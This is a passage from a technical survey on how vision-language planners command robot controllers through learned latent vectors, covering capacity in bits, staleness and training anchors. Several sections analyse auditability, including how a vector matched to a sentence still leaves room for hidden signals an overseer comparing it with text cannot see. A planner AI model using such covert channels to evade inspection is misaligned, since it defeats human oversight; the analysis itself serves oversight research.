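The method worked well even when each goal was only two numbers. In simulated tasks with a four-legged robot, it was the only learned representation that performed nearly as well as using the robot's true position as the goal. Most alternatives, which included end-to-end training and using the whole observation as the goal, made no progress. When a tiny top-down image replaced the robot's coordinates, the learned codes still traced the shape of the corridor. Codes from an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct its input, did poorly except with a simple point-shaped robot. To allow reconstruction, these codes must include details like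 joint speeds, which matter little to the route.

In another task, the robot had to push a small block through a corridor. Nachum and colleagues altered either the robot's or the block's position in the observation and measured how far the code moved. The code was far more sensitive to the block's position, except near the start, where both mattered. This suits a task that rewards moving the block, but such a code would be less useful for predicting where the robot itself is about to go.

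True coordinates aren't necessarily the best goals either. *Probabilistic Subgoal Representations for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) also used two learned numbers. After five million steps, its agent succeeded in 96% of maze runs and 74% of runs in which it had to push a block into a chasm and cross. With true coordinates as goals, the success rates were 64% and 28%. The method treats the encoder's output as a noisy measurement of the correct code. It uses a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, to encode the assumption that similar states have similar codes and to adjust the mapping from states to codes as the robot explores. Training also places the codes of successive states close together and those of states 50 steps apart further from each other.

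Distances between the resulting codes roughly matched the number of steps between places. The codes stayed stable as training continued, whereas those of two competing methods kept shifting when the researchers added noise to the robot's position. Both properties help a planner, which needs to know how far away a subgoal is and needs each command to keep the same meaning. But the code for a state depends on the states before it, so an overseer couldn't reproduce it from a single camera frame.

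### Enough for value, enough for action

HIQL's vectors keep the information its value function needs to estimate the distance to a goal. *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (Hyeon, Park et al., 2026) shows that this information may not be enough to choose an action. For example, if an agent is at position $s$ on a line of integers and each goal $g$ is encoded as its distance, $|s - g|$, then the goals $s+1$ and $s-1$ both get the code 1. The code predicts their equal values perfectly, but the agent must step right to reach $s+1$ and left to reach $s-1$.

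They call a vector $Z$ action-sufficient if

$$I(A; G \mid S, Z) = 0,$$

which means that someone who knows the state $S$ and the vector $Z$ would gain nothing from the full goal $G$ when predicting the best action $A$. Training the encoder together with the controller pushes this quantity down. If the controller's imitation loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible value, the quantity is at most $\varepsilon$.

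In a simulated task with three cubes, a variant of HIQL succeeded 16% of the time with value-based codes and 41% with codes trained through the controller. With full states as subgoals, which omit nothing but are harder to predict, it succeeded 23% of the time. To check that planning errors weren't causing the poor results with value-based codes, Hyeon and colleagues also gave subgoals from optimal paths to both kinds of controller. The value-based controller still did much worse.

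Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints*, makes a similar point about learned states in general. A state that is sufficient to predict what the camera will show may omit distinctions that affect which action is best. For planning, Kim asks that distances in the latent space reflect how hard it is to get from one state to another, and argues that a state should discard whatever interferes with its purpose.

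### Enough for control, but not for an audit

The condition in the bound covers every result the robot can bring about and doesn't involve the task's reward, so the guarantee applies to any reward that depends on states and stays within $R_{\max}$. However, the vector only has to pick out a result for the robot to produce, so it may not contain everything an overseer needs.

Suppose a child is standing near the dishwasher, and nothing the arm does in the next ten steps can change where the child stands. The planner can then specify any achievable result with a vector that omits the child. An overseer could find the child in the camera recording, but couldn't tell from the vector whether the planner had taken the child into account. The vector can also omit the reason for a goal. The planner may set the goal of moving the mug off the counter because the owner asked for it to be washed, or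 because the planner misclassified it as rubbish. Both reasons lead to the same next state and can produce the same vector.

Action sufficiency requires even less, because two subgoals can share a vector whenever they call for the same movements. An auditor would need the vector to help answer questions such as "did the planner detect the child?" The vector $Z$ is sufficient for such a question only if $H(X \mid S, Z) = 0$, meaning that $Z$ and the state $S$ together leave no uncertainty about the answer $X$. Neither near-optimal reward nor action sufficiency implies this. Kim lists six roles for a latent state, including prediction, planning and memory, but informing an overseer isn't among them, so a planning vector that omits the child may still do everything its role requires.

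Good performance doesn't show what a vector contains either. *Dual Goal Representations* (2025) encodes a goal by how long it takes to get there from every other state, which is provably enough for optimal goal-reaching. In *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?*, Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) computed these travel times exactly for a simulated maze, then added noise to them before training. With the most noise, the codes ranked distant goals in roughly reverse order, yet success fell by only 5 to 6 percentage points, a drop that could be due to chance. The noise for each goal stayed fixed during training, so each goal probably kept a recognisable code even though the distances were wrong. These agents had no planner, but a controller that receives subgoals from one could use arbitrary codes in the same way.

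A subgoal vector may also contain information the task doesn't need. If $f$ copied the entire state, the planner could specify any target exactly, but the vector might then include the child's face or a letter lying on the counter. The bound allows this because it limits only what a vector may lose.

### Counting bits

When the high-level policy chooses among $N$ possible commands, its choice carries at most $\log_2 N$ bits, so a yes-or-no choice carries at most one bit.

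| Command | Calculation | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Director's goal code | 8 choices among 8 symbols | 24 bits |
| Two-number goal, 32 bits per number | $2 \times 32$ | 64 bits |
| Ten text tokens, 32,000-word vocabulary | $10 \times \log_2 32{,}000$ | about 150 bits |
| HIQL's ten numbers, 32 bits each | $10 \times 32$ | 320 bits |
| 4,096 numbers, 16 bits each | $4{,}096 \times 16$ | 65,536 bits |

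By this count, the largest vector could hold as much information as about 4,400 tokens (words or parts of words), or several pages of text. Director has $8^8 = 16{,}777{,}216$ possible goals, so each goal carries up to 24 bits. Its maze tasks run at 50 steps a second and the planner sends a new goal every eight steps, so it can pass on up to 150 bits a second, about as much as one ten-token sentence.

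Hafner and colleagues chose a discrete code to make the planner's job easier. Director's world model represents a state as 1,024 continuous numbers, and a planner would struggle to set them all to specify a good goal. A single list of goals would need about one entry for every distinct state, and what the planner learned about one entry would not apply to the others. Splitting the code into eight separate choices lets goals share parts. Continuous codes have the advantage of letting gradients through, and a small error in the command usually produces a nearby goal.

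Discrete codes also let an auditor list every possible goal. Decoding every goal that Director can send would take less than five hours at a thousand codes a second. But a short code isn't necessarily readable, and the controller's response to each goal still depends on the state it is in.

### Storage is only an upper limit

*A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) compares about 15 bits for a text token with 40,960 bits for a hidden state of 2,560 numbers, and describes a "bandwidth gap" of about 2,700 times. The comparison overstates the difference because it counts every bit of storage as if it carried information. If a planner sends only four different vectors, each vector conveys at most two bits, however many numbers it contains.

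*Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026) uses a better formula for the capacity of one vector, $d_{\text{eff}} \log_2 B$. Here $d_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of coordinates that can vary usefully, and $B$ is the number of values that a receiver can tell apart in each. With 20 such coordinates and four distinguishable values, a 4,096-number vector carries at most 40 bits. Designers can lower the limit in several ways:

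- Quantization rounds each number to one of a few levels. With four levels, the 4,096 numbers carry at most 8,192 bits.
- Noise blurs nearby values together. If a coordinate's signal has three times the variance of added Gaussian noise, Shannon's formula gives $\tfrac12 \log_2(1+3) = 1$ bit, or at most 4,096 bits for the vector.
- A bottleneck forces the command through a smaller code. Director's controller receives 1,024 numbers, but a decoder computes them from the 24-bit code, so they can't convey more of the planner's choice than that code does.

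How much information a vector conveys also depends on the model that reads it. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) froze a language model and adjusted one input vector until the model could reproduce a chosen text from it. For Llama-3.2-1B, a 32,768-bit vector reduced the model's uncertainty about the text by about 2,120 bits, or 6% of the vector's size. Larger Llama models extracted more, up to about 4,870 bits. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) kept only the first few layers of models, and capacity fell as they kept fewer. A small controller might likewise extract less from a vector than a large language model. But even 6% of a 65,536-bit vector is almost 4,000 bits, far more than a command like "pick up the mug" requires.

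Text also carries less information in practice than its theoretical limit, since most strings of ten tokens are gibberish. *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (2026) describes a memory task in which 7 to 17 tokens could in theory hold the entire state. The language model reading it back needed about 20 tokens of ordinary language for each component, and a terser code made it less reliable. This redundancy slows the commands of a planner that writes sentences, while a planner that sends vectors can leave out whatever its controller doesn't need.

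## How a vision-language model commands a robot through a vector

Language models produce words, so they need extra components to command a robot through a vector. *From LLMs to Actions* (Shentu, Wu et al., 2024) describes a simple design called Latent Codes as Bridges (LCB). The models it uses are now outdated, but the paper covers the whole path from instruction to movement and compares the vector with planners that send sentences.

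### From an instruction to a movement

LCB connects two models that already worked separately. The planner is LLaVA, a VLM with seven billion parameters, which are the adjustable numbers in a network. The controller is a much smaller policy that had already learned to follow short commands. In one set of tests, a simulated arm pushes coloured blocks around a table, and the user asks it to move the block nearest the bottom right corner to another block of a similar colour. Working out which blocks these are is the planner's job. The command then travels as follows:

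1. The planner receives the instruction and a camera image, and writes a reply that names the two blocks it has picked out, for example a blue cube and a blue moon-shaped block.
2. It adds a special token, ACT, which the researchers put into its vocabulary. The training examples include this token whenever a request calls for movement.
3. The last layer of the planner computes an embedding for every token. LCB takes the one at ACT.
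4. A linear layer converts this embedding into a vector $z$ of the size that the controller accepts.
5. The controller computes each action from its latest observation and the vector, $a_t = \pi(o_t, z)$.

The token is always the same, but its embedding depends on everything before it, including the image, the instruction and the reply. The controller receives only this vector, so the reply doesn't steer the arm directly.

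The planner runs once every 40 steps, and the controller keeps using the latest vector in between. Shentu and colleagues found no significant benefit from running the planner more often on these tasks. For longer jobs, such as pushing all the red blocks into a corner, the planner also has to recognise when one subtask ends and the next begins. The researchers labelled each training example as the start, middle or end of the job, or as a transition between subtasks, and gave the planner its previous action as context. The planner also learns to command no movement once the job is done, because the arm would otherwise keep moving at random.

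### Three losses and two stages

The training loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{policy}} + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + \lambda_3 \mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}}.$$

The weights $\lambda$ set how much each part counts. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{policy}}$ measures the error in the controller's actions, which on the block tasks is the squared distance from the demonstrated action. The gradient of this loss passes back through $z$ into the planner, so training is end to end. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}$ is the usual next-token prediction loss, with ACT as one more token to predict.

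$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}}$ pulls the vector towards an embedding of the correct text command, such as "move the blue cube to the blue moon". The embedding comes from CLIP, a network that learned to match images with their captions. CLIP stays frozen, so training can't move the text embedding towards the vector. In the paper, this term is printed as the cosine similarity between the two embeddings, but it would need a minus sign to pull them together.

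This term, unlike a loss on actions alone, favours one code for the subgoals over others, because rotating all the vectors would move them away from the text embeddings. Shentu and colleagues found they needed it to keep the vectors aligned with the descriptions the controller had learned from. Later systems such as LeVERB and DIAL also use auxiliary losses.

Training has two stages because the controller can't use the planner's first vectors, and the resulting errors would make joint training unstable. The first stage freezes the controller, which already works, and trains only the planner until its vectors suit the controller. The second stage trains both. LoRA limits how much the planner changes by leaving its original weights alone and training small matrices added to them.

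### How much of the gain comes from the vector

LCB averaged an 80% success rate on Language Table, the standard version of the block tasks. The original controller, which learned from the same demonstrations and receives the instruction as text, reached 77%.

The gap was wider on CALVIN, where a simulated arm works at a desk and gets five instructions in a row, each only after completing the one before. The researchers trained LCB in three environments and tested it in a fourth, with instructions that GPT-4 had reworded. They compared it with 3D Diffuser Actor, the same kind of controller that LCB uses, but with the instruction as its direct input:

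| CALVIN result | 3D Diffuser Actor | LCB |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the first task | 65.2% | 73.6% |
| Completed all five tasks | 6.1% | 9.9% |
| Average number completed in a row | 1.42 | 1.78 |

Neither comparison isolates the effect of the vector, because LCB also adds LLaVA, a seven-billion-parameter language model. 3D Diffuser Actor encodes instructions with CLIP and copes badly with wording that differs from its training data. LLaVA handles paraphrases better, and it might have helped just as much by rewording each instruction to match the training data and sending the policy that sentence instead of a vector. Shentu and colleagues suspect that the gain on Language Table came from both the vector's flexibility and the language model's extra capacity.

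The most informative test of LCB compares it with another copy of its language model, LLaVA, trained to write the controller's command as a sentence instead of a vector. On block tasks that require reasoning, the sentence version did about as well as a controller that received the correct command directly. LCB matched that level and in some cases exceeded it. On the sorting tasks, LCB did better than the planners that sent sentences.

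But this test changed more than the format, because LCB's controller continued to learn on the new tasks together with the planner, while the sentence version trained only LLaVA and kept the original controller. Some of LCB's advantage may therefore come from the controller's extra training. On the reasoning tasks, a vector could also add little, since a correct sentence already gave the controller nearly everything it could use.

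Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2024) compared HiRT with RT-1, a small policy that receives an embedding of the instruction. In a simulated kitchen, HiRT succeeded on 80.8% of familiar tasks and RT-1 on 63.8%. When the researchers changed the colours of the scene, these rates fell to 76% and 33%. HiRT's vector comes from a VLM that processes both the camera image and the instruction, whereas RT-1's embedding represents only the instruction.

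A third system in the same test helps to separate the two explanations. Its VLM produced actions directly instead of passing a command to a separate controller, and it reached 73.4% on the familiar kitchen tasks. A system with a large VLM but no vector therefore achieved more than half of HiRT's advantage over RT-1. The same was true in the recoloured scenes.

HiRT's speed can't explain the rest of its lead over RT-1, because RT-1 ran about twice as fast. When objects moved during the task, RT-1 succeeded 18% of the time and HiRT succeeded 75% of the time.

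None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the command format, which would require keeping the planner, controller, training data and update rate the same. They show, mostly in simulation, that a vector can work at least as well as a sentence, but not how much better it is. The earlier experiment by Chen, Bhatia and colleagues is a reason for caution, because their readable commands improved greatly once they included points, paths and elementary motions, while the systems compared with LCB sent only short sentences.

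### Helix: one vector for 22 to 29 movements

Figure's Helix (2025) applies the same idea to the whole upper body of a humanoid robot. One of its demonstrations uses the instruction "Pick up the desert item", with a toy cactus among the objects in front of the robot. Figure describes the following steps:

1. The planner, a VLM with seven billion parameters, receives a camera image, the positions of the wrists and fingers, and the instruction. It condenses them into a single vector.
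2. It writes the vector into a piece of memory that both models can access, replacing the previous one, and starts again with the latest image.
3. The controller, which has 80 million parameters and its own processor, reads this memory 200 times a second. A small layer converts the vector into the same form as the controller's visual features, and the vector joins the sequence as one more item.
4. The controller outputs targets for the wrists, fingers, torso and head, 35 joint directions in all. It also outputs an estimate of how much of the task is complete.

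Only the planner receives the words "desert item", so the vector has to contain enough information to single out the cactus. It might encode the kind of object, its place in the image, which hand to use or some combination, and the robot's success doesn't show which. People can read the completion estimate, which is a number, but it indicates only progress, not the goal.

Figure trained both models together on about 500 hours of demonstrations by remote operators. The recordings didn't come with instructions, so another VLM generated an instruction that could have led to the actions in each clip. The gradient of the action error passes from the controller through the vector into the planner. Unlike LCB, Helix as Figure describes it has no extra loss that ties the vector to a sentence.

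Helix 02 (2026) adds a third layer, a network with 10 million parameters that turns the controller's targets into motor commands 1,000 times a second while keeping the robot balanced. The controller still outputs targets 200 times a second, but now for the whole body. The new network learned from more than 1,000 hours of human motion and from simulation, and according to Figure it replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code.

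The robot therefore has two command interfaces, and people can read only the lower one, which carries joint targets. An engineer can plot these targets and compare them with the resulting movements, but the planner's vectors have no scale that would allow this comparison. During the four-minute dishwasher run, the robot performed 61 separate actions in the right order, all commanded through these vectors.

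Helix 02 also weakens one argument for sending vectors, which is that they can in principle carry information about touch. The robot's fingertip sensors and palm cameras feed the controller directly, so it can adjust its grip on a wet mug without the planner specifying a force.

### One vector, many features or a layer

HiRT and Helix both condense the planner's work into one vector. HiRT takes all the embeddings from the last layer of its VLM, and a small attention layer, which learns how much weight each should get, combines them. The result acts on the controller in several places. In one of them, it scales and shifts the controller's visual features:

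$$\hat H = (W_\gamma x)\cdot H + W_\beta x.$$

Here $x$ is the planner's vector, $H$ is the controller's features, and $W_\gamma$ and $W_\beta$ are learned matrices. The vector can amplify some features of the image and suppress others, which might make the controller more responsive to the mug than to the wine glass. When Zhang and colleagues removed the other routes by which the vector enters the controller, success on the familiar kitchen tasks fell from 80.8% to 64.2%, so how the controller uses a vector can matter about as much as what the vector contains.

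In NVIDIA's GR00T N1 (2025), a model for humanoid robots with freely available weights, the VLM passes a set of features instead of a single vector to the controller, a diffusion transformer. The two are trained together. The controller starts with random noise and refines it step by step into a sequence of movements. Kadam and Parsa list 10 VLM updates and 120 actions a second, or 12 actions per update. The controller can draw on details that a single vector might lose, but an auditor has more to record and examine.

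*Fast-in-Slow* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) went further and put the controller inside the planner. Its language model has 32 blocks, which normally run one after another to produce text. The last few blocks also serve as the controller, which therefore keeps part of what the VLM learned from the internet. A new, separate controller would lack that knowledge. These blocks take features from a block in the middle of the network, add fresh images, joint positions and 3D measurements, and output movements by diffusion. Using more than two blocks for the controller barely improved performance.

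On ten simulated tasks, Fast-in-Slow succeeded 69% of the time, against 61% for CogACT, which has a separate controller and a language model of the same size. Fast-in-Slow also ran more than twice as fast, at 21.9 actions a second, and reached 117.7 when it predicted eight actions at a time. But the two systems again differ in several ways. Fast-in-Slow also had 3D measurements as input, and its success rate dropped when the researchers removed them.

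| System | What the planner passes | Controller steps per update |
|---|---|---|
| LCB | One vector, taken from the ACT token | 40 on the block tasks |
| HiRT | One vector, combined from the last layer's embeddings | Adjustable, 6 in a test of delay |
| Helix | One vector | About 22 to 29 |
| GR00T N1 | A set of features | 12 |
| Fast-in-Slow | Features from a middle layer | 4 in the best version |

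### Commands that are out of date

Helix's controller gets a new vector 7 to 9 times a second, or every 111 to 143 milliseconds. If the planner needs this whole interval to process an image, the image is one interval old when the vector arrives and about two intervals old just before the next vector replaces it. If someone slides the mug along the counter at 20 centimetres a second, the mug can end up 4 to 6 centimetres from its position in the image.

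This matters if the vector encodes a position, because the gripper may miss the mug. If the vector identifies the mug instead, the controller can find it in its own camera image, which is much more recent.

Controllers can learn to tolerate some delay. During training, Figure gives Helix's planner older input than the controller, with a gap that matches the delay on the real robot. HiRT instead trains with images from randomly chosen earlier moments, which prepares the controller for a range of delays. Zhang and colleagues tested how much this helps, by comparing it with a version whose vectors were always up to date during training. On familiar tasks, the success rates were:

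| Training | New vector at every step | New vector every six steps |
|---|---|---|
| Up-to-date images only | 96.7% | 52.2% |
| Randomly older images | 94.2% | 63.4% |

Old commands lowered the success rate with either kind of training. The random images recovered only about a quarter of the loss, and they made even less difference on unfamiliar tasks (52.5% against 50%). But using old commands let the robot run almost seven times as fast, at 13.4 steps a second instead of 2.

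The other systems gave different results. LCB showed no noticeable loss in performance when it waited 40 steps between updates, and Fast-in-Slow performed better with an update every four steps than with one at every step. Chen, Liu and colleagues suggest that the controller gets a richer set of observations when the two models run at different rates.

For LCB, a plausible explanation is that training pulls its vector towards a sentence about the current subtask. A sentence like "Move the blue cube to the blue moon" stays correct until the cube arrives, however much the arm moves. HiRT's vector isn't trained this way and may include details of the scene that change at every step. The blocks in LCB's tests also moved only when the arm pushed them.

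If this explanation is right, more abstract commands should stay valid for longer, which would help designers whose planners are slow. *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* (易, 2026), a Chinese technology report, gives 18.56 seconds as the time GPT-6 Astra took for one inference in a robot test. A controller running at Helix's rate would take about 3,700 steps in that time. In a busy kitchen, a description of the mug's current position would be out of date by then, but the command "put the mug in the dishwasher" might still be valid.

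Kadam and Parsa describe AsyncVLA, a navigation system that tolerates delays of up to six seconds. A large model runs on a remote computer, and a small model on the robot refines its output. In trials among pedestrians, the robot reached its goal without a collision 85% of the time.

Stale commands also make failures harder to explain. Gao and colleagues give the example of a gripper that closes without securing a cup. The failed grasp looks the same whether the estimate of the cup's position was old, the grasp was unsuitable, or the movement came too late. To distinguish these causes in a system like Helix, an investigator would need the image that the planner used for the command and the image that the controller had when it acted, so a log of the vectors would also have to include the times of their source images.

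### Keeping the controller's error out of the planner

End-to-end training is a main attraction of vectors, but designers often limit or prevent it. A new controller makes large, uninformative errors, and passing them back can damage what the VLM learned from text and images. Kadam and Parsa describe knowledge insulation, which blocks the controller's gradients from reaching the VLM. The VLM learns about movement by predicting actions as tokens instead.

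NVIDIA trained the VLM and the controller together in GR00T N1, then froze the VLM in N1.5. Between the two versions, a humanoid's success rate in a test of following spoken or written instructions rose from 46.6% to 93.3%. NVIDIA also changed the training data, the training objective and the connection between the two models, so freezing may not account for the whole improvement. In the next version, N1.6, NVIDIA unfroze only the top four layers of the VLM.

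Fast-in-Slow can't separate its planner from its controller in this way because the two share blocks. It protects the planner with a second loss for predicting tokens, which can represent actions or plans in words. Without this loss, success fell from 69% to 62%. LCB's language loss and separate action token have a similar purpose. When LLaVA was trained to output only commands for the controller, it lost its ability to chat.

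These choices affect what the vector encodes. With full end-to-end training, the planner can develop an encoding specific to one controller. If the VLM is frozen, its features remain the ones it used to describe images and answer questions, and the controller has to learn to extract what it needs from them. Those features weren't designed as commands, but anyone with a copy of the VLM can study them outside the robot.

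### The latest versions

In September 2026 Figure released Helix 2.5. IT之家's *人形机器人可“自主做家务”，Figure发布Helix 2.5模型* (2026) reports that robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 homes where Figure had collected no data beforehand. Pretraining on recordings of human behaviour raised the success rate from 8% to 56%, with the same architecture and task-specific data. This is a larger gain than any LCB or HiRT achieved by adding a vector.

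NVIDIA's newest model, GR00T 2, moves away from the earlier split between a VLM and an action module. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) presents it as one of several new tools, including world action models, which predict movements and their consequences. According to 易, a single diffusion transformer in GR00T 2 generates future camera images and actions together. For a robot inserting a part into a slot, it predicts both the arm's path and what happens when the part touches the slot.

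A separate reasoning model above GR00T 2 plans the task and checks progress. In tests, the two together successfully assembled each of three toys in 97% or 98% of attempts. A faster version, Turbo, takes about 124 milliseconds per prediction, roughly the time between two commands in the original Helix. NVIDIA planned to release the weights in December 2026.

Predicting images and actions in the same network gives an overseer images to inspect, although a plausible image doesn't prove that the actions follow from it. Docca also describes robots that run "interpretable code" written by general-purpose AI agents, so NVIDIA is promoting readable commands too. The best general-purpose models are now good enough to control robots themselves. GPT-6 Astra reached 74.8% in the test where it took 18.56 seconds per inference. LCB's comparison with untrained planners, the strongest of which was GPT-4V,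 is therefore a poor guide to how a current model would do with sentences or code.

### What the companies leave out

Figure has published the number of parameters in Helix's planner and controller and the rates at which they run, but not the size of the vector or the name of the VLM that produces it. For Helix 02, it gives the rates of the two lower layers but describes the planner only as slow. Its announcements also report no test comparing the vector with a sentence as the command, so the largest published demonstrations of latent commands add little measured evidence in their favor.

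Figure is not unusual in this. Google's Gemini Robotics divides its work between a VLM in a data centre and a decoder on the robot, and takes about a quarter of a second from input to action. Kadam and Parsa point out that its developers don't explain how the two parts connect or were trained. GR00T is more open, since anyone can download the weights and inspect the features directly. But only N1 has a paper, and Kadam and Parsa warn that outsiders can't check the data and evaluations behind N1.5 to N1.7 to the same standard.

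The company behind Helix has not published the size of its vector, though it could easily do so, and outsiders need that size to calculate an upper limit on how much information the planner can pass on. At 16 bits per number and 9 vectors a second, the limit would be about 74,000 bits a second for a vector of 512 numbers and 590,000 for one of 4,096.

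## Training the vector to match text, motion or future images

As far as Figure has described, only errors in the robot's actions shape the vector in Helix. Other designers add an auxiliary loss, an extra training term that pulls the vector towards a known target:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{action}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}}.$$

The target, or anchor, can be the embedding of a sentence, a series of body poses or the features of a future camera image, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training pulls the vector toward it. An overseer who can compute the same anchor can compare a command with it. For the kitchen robot, the overseer could check whether the vector lies closer to the embedding of "pick up the mug" or of "pick up the wine glass". Designers mostly add these losses to make robots succeed more often, and their experiments mostly measure success.

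### Matching a sentence

The text loss in LCB is an anchor of this kind. Cui, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *OpenHelix*, rebuilt the design with a LLaVA planner and the same type of controller, then switched the text loss on and off. They also varied how much of the planner could change during training. These are the average numbers of CALVIN tasks, out of five, that the robot completed in a row:

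| What training changed in the planner | With text loss | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.30 | 3.33 |
| Only the embedding of the ACT token | 3.28 | 3.45 |
| The language model's weights | 3.53 | 3.13 |

Each figure comes from 100 test sequences, so the smaller differences may be chance. The loss helped only when training changed the language model. Cui and colleagues think that without the loss, the planner's changing vectors disrupt what the controller had already learned about combining commands with sensor readings. The order of training mattered far more than the loss. Every version failed every task when they skipped a first stage that fits the layer connecting the two models.

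To find out what the vector contained, researchers looked up the words closest to it while a blue block slid to the left. The closest words named the object, the action and the spatial relation in the instruction, along with some noise. "Right" scored higher than "left" throughout, whichever way the arm moved, and the scores barely changed over time. Running the planner once every 60 steps worked about as well as running it at every step. These results fit the earlier explanation that LCB tolerates old commands because its vector mostly restates the instruction.

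However, the word list seems incomplete. When the researchers retrained the system without giving the planner any images, the score fell from 3.45 to 1.77, so the vector must normally carry visual information that the controller uses. An overseer who read only the nearest words would see "mug" and not know what else the controller had received.

Cui and colleagues then added a different anchor by training a small network to predict the gripper's position, rotation and opening from the vector. The score rose from 3.45 to 4.01 on the 100 sequences, but only from 3.30 to 3.45 on the full set of 1,000. With reworded instructions, it rose from 1.72 to 2.26. *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment* (2026) describes a related loss that trains the VLM to predict the direction of each demonstrated movement in words. When a model is trained on actions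 alone, its words can contradict the movement the scene requires.

### What a match leaves free

Even a close match with a sentence constrains only part of the vector. Suppose the subgoal vector $v$ and the text embedding $t$ both have length 1, and training has brought their cosine similarity to 0.9. Then

$$v = 0.9\,t + r, \qquad r \perp t, \qquad \lVert r \rVert^2 = 1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19.$$

So 19% of the vector's squared length comes from components perpendicular to $t$. The text loss limits the size of this remainder but not its direction, which can vary across the other 511 dimensions of the 512-dimensional space.

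For example, let $u$ be one of these directions. The planner could send $0.9\,t + 0.44\,u$ when a child is near the dishwasher and $0.9\,t - 0.44\,u$ when nobody is there. Both vectors match "pick up the mug" with a similarity of 0.9, so an overseer comparing them with sentences would get the same answer for both. But their similarity to each other is only $0.81 - 0.19 = 0.62$, and a controller that computes $u \cdot v$ can tell them apart and move differently.

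If the planner used all 511 directions, with a component of plus or minus 0.019 in each, it could in principle send 511 yes-or-no signals alongside the sentence. Noise would reduce this number. A closer match leaves less room, but the room shrinks slowly:

| Cosine similarity | Share of squared length left free |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2% |
| 0.9 | 19% |
| 0.7 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 75% |

Cosine similarity also ignores length, so even a perfect match leaves one number free unless the designers fix the length.

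The calculation shows what the loss permits, but training may not use all of it. Training on the action loss will tend to fill the remainder with information that improves the robot's movements, such as the exact position of the mug's handle. A designer could remove the remainder by replacing $v$ with the embedding of the nearest sentence, but then the planner would be sending sentences again.

### Matching a movement

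Sentences describe whole-body movement poorly, so *LeVERB* (Xue, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives a humanoid robot a learned vocabulary of motions. The planner processes camera images and an instruction 10 times a second and sends a vector $z$ to the controller, which outputs joint commands 50 times a second. The controller receives neither the images nor the instruction, so $z$ must carry both the location of a chair and the instruction to sit on it.

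The training has three steps:

1. The researchers adapted recorded human motions to the robot's body and rendered 154 of them in a simulator, each in 100 randomised scenes with written instructions. They added 460 motions with text but no images.
2. The planner learns together with two helper networks. An encoder receives the poses that come next, and a decoder reconstructs them from the current pose $s_t$ and $z$.
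3. The researchers freeze the planner and train the controller to imitate expert policies that already track the recorded motions. The controller receives vectors sampled from the planner's distribution.

The loss in the second step is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert D(s_t, z) - s_{t+1:t+M} \rVert^2 + \beta_1 D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\Vert\, p) + \beta_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{disc}}.$$

The first term, the anchor, ties $z$ to the next $M$ poses. In the second, $p$ is the planner's Gaussian distribution over vectors, with mean $\mu_\rho$, and $q$ is the distribution used for reconstruction, whose mean $\mu_\rho + \mu_E$ includes the encoder's contribution. This term discourages the encoder from adding information that the planner could infer from the image and text. In the third, a discriminator network predicts from $z$ whether the planner received a real image or noise in its place, and training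 pushes the planner to make this prediction fail, so that motions with and without images share one latent space.

Separate training makes the vectors easier to interpret because the link between vectors and poses is fixed before the controller starts to learn. An engineer could run the decoder on a command and draw the poses it predicts. These poses would be approximate because the working robot uses only $\mu_\rho$, without the detail the encoder provides.

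The anchor is still partial because the planner's mean $\mu_\rho$ appears in both $q$ and $p$ and cancels out of the second term. That term therefore doesn't limit what else the mean contains. The third term removes information about whether the planner had an image, which an auditor might want.

LeVERB succeeded in 58.5% of simulated runs, averaged over ten task settings with 20 runs each. A simpler hierarchy without random sampling of $z$ succeeded in 7.5%. Removing only the discriminator lowered the success rate to 33%, and removing only the encoder lowered it to 53%. Success rates varied widely between tasks. In uncluttered scenes the robot walked to a target in front of it in 80% of runs and to one behind it in 30%, but it walked to a chair and sat down in only 5%.

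Xue and colleagues compared LeVERB with altered versions, but none of these was trained jointly without the pose anchor, so the results don't show how much the anchor adds. For the demonstration on a real robot, they replayed vectors recorded in simulation. This showed that the controller can follow those vectors on real hardware, but it didn't test the planner with a real camera.

### Matching a future image

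An image encoder can provide a more detailed anchor without requiring anyone to write descriptions. Chen, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, trained a planner to predict what the camera's view will look like a short time later, as features instead of pixels. An encoder divides an image into 64 patches and computes features for each. The planner outputs a matching set $x_t$, and the loss compares it with the features of the real image $H$ steps later, where $H$ was 16 in simulation:

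$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{world}} = \lVert x_t - \text{Enc}(o_{t+H}) \rVert^2.$$

The controller compares $x_t$ with the features of the current image and works out the movements that lead from one to the other. It doesn't receive the instruction. The image encoder stays frozen, so the meaning of the features can't shift during training.

The planner and controller first train separately. The planner trains on $\mathcal{L}_{\text{world}}$ alone, while the controller receives the features of real future images as its commands. They then train together on the sum of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{world}}$ and the action loss, whose gradient also updates the planner through $x_t$. On a real humanoid, skipping the separate stage lowered average success on familiar tasks from 77.5% to 57.5%.

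The joint stage deliberately loosens the anchor. Chen and colleagues want $x_t$ to become suited to motor control and not remain a pure prediction of the image. A simplified case shows the effect. Suppose training could choose $x$ freely for one example whose true future features are $y$. At the minimum the gradients of the two losses cancel, so

$$2(x - y) + \nabla_x \mathcal{L}_{\text{action}} = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad x = y - \tfrac12 \nabla_x \mathcal{L}_{\text{action}}.$$

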